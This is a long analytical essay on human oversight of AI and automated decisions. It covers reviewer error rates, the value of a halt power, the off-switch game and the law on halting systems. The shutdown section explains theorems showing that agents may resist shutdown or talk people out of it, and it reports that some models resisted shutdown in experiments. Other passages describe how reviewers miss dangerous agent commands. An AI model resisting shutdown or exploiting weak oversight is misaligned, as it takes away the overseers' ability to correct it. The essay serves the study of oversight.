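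*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports this as a drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill. It also notes that patients were not randomly assigned, so the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain some of the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

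A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the system and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the system, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was not clearly different from the starting rate.

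These results are less contradictory than they look. Allowing for chance, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by up to 24% in the Norwegian study, and the odds of finding an adenoma could have fallen by as little as 11% in the Polish one. The two studies also counted different growths. Neither is much of a guide to the benefits officer's case, because the colonoscopy doctors went on examining every patient themselves. If she only reads the program's decisions for several years, she will lose far more practice than they did.

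### Policies that rely on the check

Many laws and policies assume that a person can catch an automated system's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

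Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms expect too much of it. An agency can get around a rule on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. People already have discretion in most high-stakes settings, and their use of it typically makes the results worse. The policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it. They suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but Green considers these conditions either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to meet.

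He then argues that such policies do harm, because a check that people cannot perform makes a faulty system look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because judges keep their discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended an algorithm for screening reports of child neglect by saying that its staff were willing to use their own judgment. If judges and staff can't reliably spot the errors, the courts and the county have accepted these tools because of a safeguard that does not work. The vendor and the agency also have less reason to fix the tool, because they can blame the person who made the final decision.

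The evidence for the first argument is good, although Green himself cites a study in which Allegheny staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The second argument is harder to prove, because it depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. The two court rulings suggest that human discretion helped the tools gain approval, but an agency might have bought the same tool anyway and run it with no check. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. He defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His evidence therefore counts against relying on an officer who reviews claims one by one, but has little bearing on an officer who can stop the program.

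The EDPS came to a similar view of oversight in 2025, when it listed twelve assumptions that it considers flawed.

| What the assumption concerns | The assumptions the EDPS rejects |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People and technology together | Automation does not influence human judgment; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; the overseer has the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; the overseer has adequate means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a system's defects |
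| The people | Overseers know what to do; they are able to do it; they have the right intentions |

In several of the EDPS's examples, people had reason not to object even if they noticed an error. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help job seekers should get. Its advisers could override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, management told staff to put volume before accuracy, and many processed the notices without a proper review. Better training in how to spot errors would have helped little in either case. It might have helped in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers reportedly did not know how to interpret a tool that scored the risk of partner violence.

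### Which remedies have measured effects

The EDPS suggests several ways to keep overseers alert but mostly gives no figures for how well they work. One is to plant errors, as airport security systems do when they project fictional weapons into X-ray images and tell the screener at once whether she caught them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets in the laboratory, and only one worked. That method used short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and it raised detection between the bursts but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

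More false alarms may be acceptable at an airport, where a mistake leads to a bag search. The benefits officer can tolerate few, because she breaks even at a mistaken override rate of about 0.6%. Planting enough errors to change her expectations would also take time. To raise the share of wrong decisions she sees from 1% to 10%, the agency would have to add 1,000 deliberately wrong decisions to the 10,000 real ones, which would take about 83 more hours to review each month.

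But planted errors are a good way to measure her performance even if they don't improve it. A hundred of them would take about eight hours to review and would show what share she catches to within about ten percentage points. Without them, she would have to review the program's entire monthly output to see that many errors. The measurement covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The agency must also make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

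Motivation seems to matter too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although a target's frequency had more influence than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports in its title that both methods help, but false feedback means misleading people about their own performance, which an agency could hardly keep doing to its staff.

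There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. Yu and colleagues recommend it so that no one reviews too much of the agents' code, but they did not test it. The EDPS mentions it mainly as a way to keep auditors and review panels impartial. If people approve more often as they complete more reviews, rotation might help, but each new reviewer needs training and lacks the experience needed to recognise some errors.

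The case for limiting caseloads is somewhat better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because a tired reviewer will approve a dangerous action. The paper relies on modelling rather than an experiment on people, but the fall in detection from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with its argument. A cap requires more staff if someone still has to review everything. At 50 claims a day each, the agency would need ten officers to review 10,000 claims in a month of 20 working days. A cap also wouldn't be enough, since the testers who saw the dangerous command early still missed it 83% of the time. Giving people more time may not help either, because forcing slower responses was one of the methods that failed in the laboratory.

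It may be better to ask people fewer and larger questions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Many of those rejections will come from users changing their minds rather than finding an error, but they suggest that people engage with a question they can understand.

The most promising remedy is probably to have the overseer reach her own judgment before she sees the system's. The EDPS recommends this for decisions that aren't urgent, because she cannot defer to an answer she has not seen. Comparing the two judgments also narrows the search for rare errors. Suppose again that the officer errs on 4% of claims, independently of the program's 1%. They will disagree on about 492 claims out of 10,000, and the program will be wrong on 96 of those. A second officer who reviews only the disagreements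 will therefore see a program error in about one claim in five instead of one in a hundred. If she corrects 60% of those errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the program's correct decisions among the disputed claims, total errors fall from 100 to about 50. Disputed claims are likely to be harder than average, but if she still corrected 60% of the errors, she would reduce the total as long as she wrongly overturned less than about 14% of the correct decisions.

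The drawback is time. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, deciding all of them that way would take more than 3,300 hours a month, and the agency bought the program to avoid that work. The agency could instead have the officer decide 500 randomly chosen claims from scratch, which would take about 170 hours. She would find only about five of the program's errors, but she would stay in practice.

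## Why a system that is usually right may still need a stop

People may be right to stop an accurate program even though, when they review its individual decisions, they catch few of its errors and spoil some of its right decisions. A program that is right 99% of the time can still do terrible harm in the other 1%, make all its mistakes at once, or very reliably pursue the wrong goal.

### What a veto is worth

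*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine built to serve a person does better by letting her switch it off. In the model, the machine is unsure what a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

If she allows every good action and blocks every bad one, waiting is at least as good as the other options, because it keeps the gains and replaces the losses with zero. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. A machine that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from her veto and loses whenever she makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and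 the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 99% and −50 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 9.4 on average. Now suppose the person with the veto blocks 10% of good actions and misses 10% of bad ones. Waiting for her is worth

0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 50 = 8.86

so her veto costs 0.54. But if the bad outcome is −5,000, acting at once is worth −40.1 and waiting is worth 3.91. She is no better at her job than before, and the machine is still right 99% of the time.

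| Harm if the action is bad | Act at once | Wait for her veto | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.4 | 8.86 | 0 |
| 110 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −40.1 | 3.91 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −90.1 | −1.09 | 0 |

This is the earlier break-even condition for errors of unequal harm, with c at 90% and f at 10%. Her veto is worth having when the harm exceeds 110. Above 8,910, the action isn't worth attempting even with her veto, because she will miss one bad action in ten. At a harm of 5,000, waiting for her is 44 better than acting at once, but her veto gains only 3.91 because doing nothing is always possible.

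Accuracy still matters. If the harm is 5,000 but the action is good 99.99% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.50 and waiting is worth 8.95, so her veto again reduces the expected value. But a test may be too small to show that a system is this reliable. If 10,000 trials produce no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. If a disaster does 50,000 in harm, that rate would mean an average loss of 15 per action, more than the 10 that a good action gains.

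A veto also helps only if the person using it catches enough of the bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a fallible person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. This is doubtful, since Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. If the person in the example caught 13.6% of the bad actions instead of 90%, waiting would be worth about −34 when the harm is 5,000, and it would be better not to attempt the action.

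For a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × q

where s is how much likelier she is, on average, to allow the action for each extra unit of value, and q is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and her choices closely track what the action is worth. The second is the cost of interrupting a machine that already has a good idea of what to do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is fallible, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

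A designer could strengthen a machine's reason to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the machine would then be worse at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth and the machine does not, an advantage she may not have in practice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) objects that the approach behind the game leaves out what the machine knows about the world that the person doesn't. If the machine has facts she lacks, she may block good actions however carefully she reasons.

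### Obedience against performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the downside of following every order. In its model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot does whatever she says, while another treats her orders as evidence of what she wants and does whatever seems best for her. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average as the first, and the two behave identically only if she never gives a wrong order.

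In simulations, the second robot's advantage grew as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more mistakes she made, the more it eventually gained by disobeying, although it learned more slowly because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

However, these results assume that the robot's model can represent everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If nothing in its model could make an order the best choice, it ignored the order. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less damage, because the robot then obeyed more and still outperformed the always-obedient one.

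A system can therefore score highly even when it has the wrong objective. Suppose the benefits agency built its program to match past decisions, using data that do not record whether a claimant has other income. The officer keeps reversing refusals to people who have none. Her overrides look like random mistakes in the program's data, and retraining the program on them won't teach it the pattern because the data don't include other income. The program will still get an excellent score if the agency also tests it against past decisions.

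Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey for a trial period while its designers count how often its own model would have led it to the same action as a person's first order. If the two rarely match, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Designers give up much less by doing so for orders to halt than for orders about every claim, because halts are rare.

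### Why a useful agent may care about its own shutdown

The robots in these models aim at what the person wants. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that may have other goals and that know people can shut them down. He proves three theorems. The first is, roughly, that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get it pressed. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

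The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one. A less patient agent would not be very useful. But Thornley shows that an agent with this preference will also give up 50 facts now if doing so prevents a shutdown and lets it discover 101 in the next period. More patient agents will give up more to control the button.

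The third theorem applies to any agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways. For example, it can rank any two outcomes, and its ranking of them doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley hopes designers can find one of these conditions that an agent can violate and still be useful. Training the agent not to tamper with the button may not be enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, and a large enough gain might outweigh its aversion to tampering.

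Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent that cares what people want should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop. He argues that Thornley's theorems lead to a catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent cares very little about human preferences, rather than just that it sometimes acts against them.

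The theorems do not show that agents will be so indifferent, but a request is weaker evidence when it comes from someone who is often wrong. In the example with a harm of 50, even an agent that wanted exactly what the person wanted would do better by avoiding her veto, and a more accurate agent would have more reason to avoid it. Making a halt depend on the agent's cooperation would therefore be unwise, especially since some models have already resisted shutdown in experiments.

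Removing the incentive can reduce performance too. Thorstad discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In his example, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to give itself more time. An ordinary agent will often press it and collect more coins, but an agent trained to be perfectly neutral presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring.

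The incentive to resist a halt doesn't apply to the benefits program, which sorts claims and makes no plans that a halt would disrupt. Thornley makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing system that doesn't represent the possibility of people shutting it down. The incentive matters for AI agents that pursue goals over many steps and can affect their own controls.

### Changed conditions and shared faults

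The benefits program's 99% accuracy applies only to the kinds of claim it was tested on. Suppose the legislature creates a new allowance and the program gets only 70% of claims for it right. If these make up a fifth of all claims, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 6.8%, even though the program is the same. If the old caseworkers kept their 4% error rate on the new claims, they would make fewer errors than the program once those claims exceeded about a tenth of the total.

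Researchers disagree about how badly systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. Thorstad criticises a model by Krakovna and Kramar in which training puts no limit on what an agent does in new situations. He argues that leading systems learn general features, so a system that refuses to steal a common kind of snake will probably also refuse to steal a rare kind that its training never covered. That seems right, so the agency should treat the new allowance as a reason to test the program again rather than as proof that it has failed. During testing, the agency could halt the program for the new claims alone.

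When one program replaces many people, a single mistake can also affect many more cases. If 40 caseworkers share 10,000 claims a month equally, one who misreads a rule affects only her own 250, while a program that misreads it applies the mistake to every claim the rule covers. Suppose the program is 99% accurate on average, so it makes an average of 100 errors a month. If the errors are independent, the monthly total will usually be between about 80 and 120. If the errors on any two claims have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 100, and a month with 300 errors is no longer remarkable. Three hundred wrongful refusals may also do more than three times the harm of 100 if they overwhelm the people who hear appeals.

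Sometimes the reason for a halt has nothing to do with accuracy. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models because someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until July 1. Even if the government's concern was justified, the halt also cut off many users who posed no danger.

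### The claim to a human decision

Some people want a person to decide their case even if a machine would decide it more accurately. European data protection law recognises a version of this claim, but Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he considers the possible justifications for the right and finds each inadequate. He would prefer a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by means other than putting a person in the loop.

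In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute that flaws in human judgment justify relying on machines instead, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is most persuasive when there is no agreed right answer, such as whether a grieving widower had a good enough excuse for claiming late, and less persuasive when the only question is whether someone's pay falls below a threshold.

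A person may also oversee a system for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish corrective roles from roles concerning resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. In a resilience role, a person can take over or shut the system down in an emergency. In a justificatory role, she gives reasons that make a decision more acceptable to the people it affects, and in a dignitary role, she protects their dignity. The calculations about overrides apply only to the corrective role. An officer with a right to halt the system fills the resilience role, but this right does little for a claimant who wants someone to listen to her.

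The agency can offer claimants a hearing without having a person decide every case. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 refused claimants ask for one. People often know when a refusal is wrong, so suppose these 300 include 30 of the 60 whom the program wrongly refused. With the same error rates as before, the officer corrects 18 wrongful refusals and makes about five overpayments. If she reviewed all 3,000 refusals, she would correct 36 and make about 59 overpayments. Hearings on request may therefore reduce errors, even though reviewing every refusal would increase them.

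### The case for keeping people out of single decisions

Rules that require human control could kill people. Suppose 1,000 patients a year come to a hospital with a treatable emergency, and an AI system detects it in 980 of them. The hospital requires a doctor to approve each alarm, and the doctors dismiss 30 of the correct ones. If a third of those patients die as a result, the rule causes ten deaths a year, and it does more harm than good unless it prevents at least as much harm by stopping false alarms. These figures are invented, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, results were worse when people made the final decision and the machine was better than they were.

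Nobody could name the ten patients, because each dismissed alarm looks like an ordinary clinical judgment. A death that a machine causes without a doctor involved is an obvious scandal, so lawmakers who respond to scandals will tend to require too much human control. Dignity is a poor defence of the rule here, since it is hard to see how a patient is better respected if she dies of a doctor's mistake rather than a machine's.

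Sometimes there is no time for human approval. Tschider, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, notes that AI can warn a driver when he is about to have an accident, and argues that AI can solve problems people can't because it makes decisions differently. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers another 30 metres if emergency braking is delayed by one second to get the driver's consent, so a law requiring that consent would in effect disable the emergency brakes.

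Some systems should therefore make individual decisions without a person. The best candidates are those that outperform people on the cases they meet in use, where people have no useful information the system lacks and the harm from any single error is limited. Designers may even need to prevent some interventions. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual control. But if an update makes a fleet of cars brake for shadows, somebody must still be able to withdraw it.

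### What separating the override from the halt achieves

Suppose the benefits program decides 500 claims a day for 240 working days a year. In some years, a fault raises its error rate from 1% to 20% for 20 days unless someone halts the program. The agency could leave the program alone, have officers review every decision, or let one officer halt the program but not change its decisions. The reviewers correct 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 2% of right ones. The officer with the power to halt takes two days to notice the fault, and also halts the program unnecessarily for five days a year. During a halt, caseworkers take over and get 4% of claims wrong.

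| Arrangement | Errors in a year without a fault | Errors in a year with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 1,200 | 3,100 |
| Review of every decision | 2,856 | 3,578 |
| Halt only | 1,275 | 1,735 |

Reviewing every decision makes things worse in both kinds of year. The power to halt adds 75 errors in a good year and prevents 1,365 in a bad one. The officer can detect the fault without being an unusually good judge of claims. If she checks 20 random claims a day and makes errors at the same rates as the reviewers, she will find about five apparent errors in two days when the program is faulty and about one when it is working.

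She should not wait until she is certain that the program is faulty. A needless halt adds 15 errors a day, because caseworkers make 20 and the working program would have made five. A missed halt adds 80, because the faulty program makes 100. If she only wants to minimize errors, she should halt the program when the chance of a fault exceeds 15/(15 + 80), or about 16%.

This threshold barely changes as the program improves. If its normal error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold would rise only to about 20%. For overrides, the same improvement would require her to be 999 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, up from 99. The difference arises because a needless halt cannot add more errors than the caseworkers make, however good the program is.

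The threshold depends much more on who takes over after a halt. If the caseworkers are out of practice and get 10% of claims wrong, the threshold rises to about 47%. If the agency has dismissed them, a halt leaves every claimant waiting, and a claimant who can't pay her rent may be no better off than if the program had wrongly refused her. An agency that removes people from individual decisions to gain accuracy may therefore find it harder to justify a halt later, unless it pays some caseworkers to stay in practice.

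A halt also offers little protection against harm done in a single irreversible act. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of an agency's records, stopping it a minute later does not help much. The agency should either remove the agent's power to delete the records or require a person to approve each deletion first, even though that person will sometimes block a safe one.

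## Who may halt a system under present law

In the calculation, the officer who halts the faulty benefits program after two days is assumed to have the authority to do so. Existing law gives her very little authority. In the European Union, the provider of a high-risk system must supply a way to stop it, the deployer must sometimes suspend its use, and regulators can order a company to withdraw it. But the officer has no right to halt it against her employer's wishes. In the United States, no law written for AI lets a public authority halt a running system, although bills before Congress would.

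### What each possible holder can see and stop

Suppose the provider sells the benefits program to 30 agencies, each of which decides 10,000 claims a month, and runs it on a cloud company's servers. An update then makes the program misread weekly payslips, causing 100 wrong decisions a month at each agency. The officer may notice first, because she sees individual decisions. Her agency also sees appeals and complaints, and it can stop using the program, but that prevents only 100 of the 3,000 wrong decisions made each month across all agencies. The provider can reverse the update or disable the program everywhere, but it may not know that people are losing their benefits until an agency tells it.

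The cloud company could cut off all 30 agencies at once, but it might also cut off other software that the provider runs on the same account. It sees accounts, traffic and computing use, which don't show whether a refusal was correct. A regulator can demand records from the companies involved, though it often depends on somebody complaining first.

| Possible holder | What it can see | What it can stop | Its position under the EU AI Act |
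|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Individual decisions and sudden changes in them | The program at one agency, if the agency lets her | The system must let her stop it, but she has no right against her employer |
| Deployer | Appeals, complaints and its own records | Its own use of the program | Must suspend use if it has reason to think there may be a risk |
| Provider | The design, the updates and reports from all its customers | The program wherever the provider still controls it | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
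| Infrastructure operator | Accounts, traffic and computing use | Everything that runs on its service | No role in halting as such |
| Public authority | Complaints and whatever records it demands | Nothing directly | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall |

Control over AI agents is even more divided. Perez points out that an agent's activity may be spread across a model, outside tools, cloud services and other people's systems, so stopping one part can leave the rest running. Different companies may have the power to revoke the agent's credentials, narrow its permissions or cut off its computing power. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face could expel OpenAI's agents from its own systems but could not shut them down. OpenAI could, but it did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days later.

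### The overseer in EU law

The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that public authorities use to grant or refuse benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the Act's rule on human oversight as of 27 July 2026, treats overrides and halts separately. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

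Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system and supplies it to the deployer. The provider must enable overseers to stop the system "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 does not specify how easy stopping it must be. The provider can build a stop function into the program or specify a procedure for the agency to follow, so stopping the system might conceivably require a telephone call to the IT department. In Hohfeld's terms, the officer gets a practical ability rather than a legal power. If she presses the button, the program stops, but her manager could restart it a minute later because Article 14 does not oblige the agency to leave it off.

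The officer's best argument for a right to halt the program is Article 26(2), which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that forbade all its overseers to stop the program would probably breach this duty. But Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so the agency could let the officer override the program's decisions while allowing only her manager to stop it.

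Article 26(2) also gives an officer no express claim against the agency if it denies her the authority to halt a system, and it does not forbid the agency to dismiss her for using that authority. The EU's directive on platform work, by contrast, protects overseers from dismissal. A court may eventually interpret the word "authority" to include such protections, but an officer deciding today whether to halt a system cannot count on that.

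Article 14(5) gives individual overseers more power over single decisions but does not let them halt the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Each of them is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, since nothing happens if either does nothing. If each of two people would reject 60% of false matches and 2% of true ones, and their mistakes were independent, together they would reject 84% of the false matches and about 4% of the true ones. That looks worthwhile where a false match could send someone to prison. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

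### What deployers and providers must do

Article 26(5) comes closest to a duty to halt. A deployer must monitor its system. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. This threshold is quite low, because a deployer can have reason to suspect a risk long before anyone proves it exists.

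However, Article 79(1) uses "risk" in a technical sense taken from EU product law, roughly a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose. The benefits program's usual 1% error rate presumably does not count as a risk in this sense, but a jump to 20% probably does, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises an entitlement to social assistance.

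The duty falls on the agency, not the officer. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence it should rest on or when operation may resume. But the officer can make the duty harder to ignore. If she writes to her manager that the program has refused every claim since nine o'clock, the agency has reason to consider that something is wrong, and its managers will find it difficult to say later that they had none. If the agency takes the law seriously, she can therefore bring about a halt even though she has no authority to order one.

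The provider has a separate duty under Article 20 to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system, as appropriate, if it has reason to consider that the system does not comply with the Act. This duty depends on non-compliance rather than risk, but a serious fault will often involve both, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. Disabling is the closest of these measures to a halt. A provider can disable a program that runs on its own servers, but perhaps not a copy that the agency has installed on the agency's servers.

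Companies that make the most capable models have not promised much more. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's standard for responsible AI, and found that none of the three safety frameworks provides for halting a model already running. The companies can do it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models from all its users in June 2026. But they have no rule about when they will, so an employee who wants a model stopped has no published commitment to cite.

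### What European regulators can order

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce EU product rules, can act under Articles 79 to 83. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, such as prohibiting the system on the national market.

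The authority can set a shorter deadline, but this is still a procedure for defective products rather than emergencies. If the benefits program had a 20% error rate and the provider took the full 15 days, the program would make 1,500 wrong decisions at a single agency in that time, in addition to those it made while the authority was evaluating it.

The effect of an order also depends on whether it requires withdrawal or recall. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, whereas a recall can disable a system that deployers already have or take it out of service. An order that only withdrew the benefits program would therefore stop new sales but leave the 30 agencies using it.

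Article 82 is especially important for accurate systems because it applies to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. If an authority finds such a risk, it must require the company to remove it. The company cannot avoid this requirement just by showing that its system has passed every required test and is right 99% of the time.

The other articles make these powers harder to evade or misuse. Article 80 lets an authority re-examine a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk, and Article 83 deals with formal failings such as a missing safety marking. Under Article 81, the European Commission decides whether a national restriction was justified if another country objects within three months or the Commission considers the restriction contrary to EU law.

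The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93(1)(c), it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under these provisions, a regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing, but cannot itself operate the stop that Article 14 requires. A public authority can operate it only if the authority is itself the deployer, as the welfare agency is. This arrangement has some merit, because a regulator with remote access to thousands of systems would attract attackers and would often know too little about what depended on each system to stop it safely. However, it causes delay and leaves the regulator dependent on a company that may disagree.

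Many of these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, including benefits programs. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Articles 14, 20 and 26 are all postponed, but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. At the end of 2026, the Commission can therefore demand the recall of a model, but the Act does not yet require the provider of a benefits program to supply a way to stop it or the agency to use one.

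### Korea and Vietnam

Under Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" of an automated service to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. As Perez notes, a shutdown requires an agency's request, so an engineer who sees the danger first has to persuade an agency to make one. A benefits program that wrongly refused thousands of people would rarely meet the urgent-danger test, because the harm is mostly financial.

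Under Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, which can also require a suspension. Deployers mainly have to report the incident and help resolve it. Vietnam thus places the duty to stop a system on the companies that can usually stop it for everyone, while the EU also places a duty to stop on the deployer, which may see the harm sooner. Having both duties would better protect the 30 agencies, because any of them could then stop its own program while the provider looked for the fault.

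### American powers borrowed from other fields

According to Perez, no American legal instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. In Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, the president recognised the risks of AI agents and highly capable models but expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new ones. Officials who want to stop a system therefore have to use a power designed for something else.

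A week after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two models. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. At about the same time, OpenAI delayed a model under protest at the government's request, although the agreements behind the request were voluntary. Export controls are a poor substitute for a power to halt because they govern who may receive a technology, and so could not stop a benefits program that harmed only Americans.

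The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further in individual cases. The photo storage company Everalbum trained a facial recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021, the FTC ordered it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from those pictures, because deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep what it had gained from them. In 2024, a court order in an FTC case barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

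These orders can end the use of a system altogether, but they come late, and compliance is hard to check because a company can copy a model in moments. In both cases the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement.

Courts can also issue injunctions, but only if someone knows that the system has harmed or threatens to harm her and can afford to sue. Perez concludes that existing institutions can stop systems once the harm is visible. They are much weaker when many small harms add up, or when a catastrophe develops too quickly for a court or agency to assemble the evidence. The weekly payslips are an example of small harms adding up. Each claimant knows only that the program refused her, which could have happened for many reasons, and cannot see the other 99 refusals.

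Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person depicted in an intimate image published without their consent can have it removed without suing. The online platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. This is closer to an override than a halt, because any software that produced the image keeps running. But the Act shows that a legislature can let the person harmed initiate a stop, rather than leaving that power to an overseer or a regulator.

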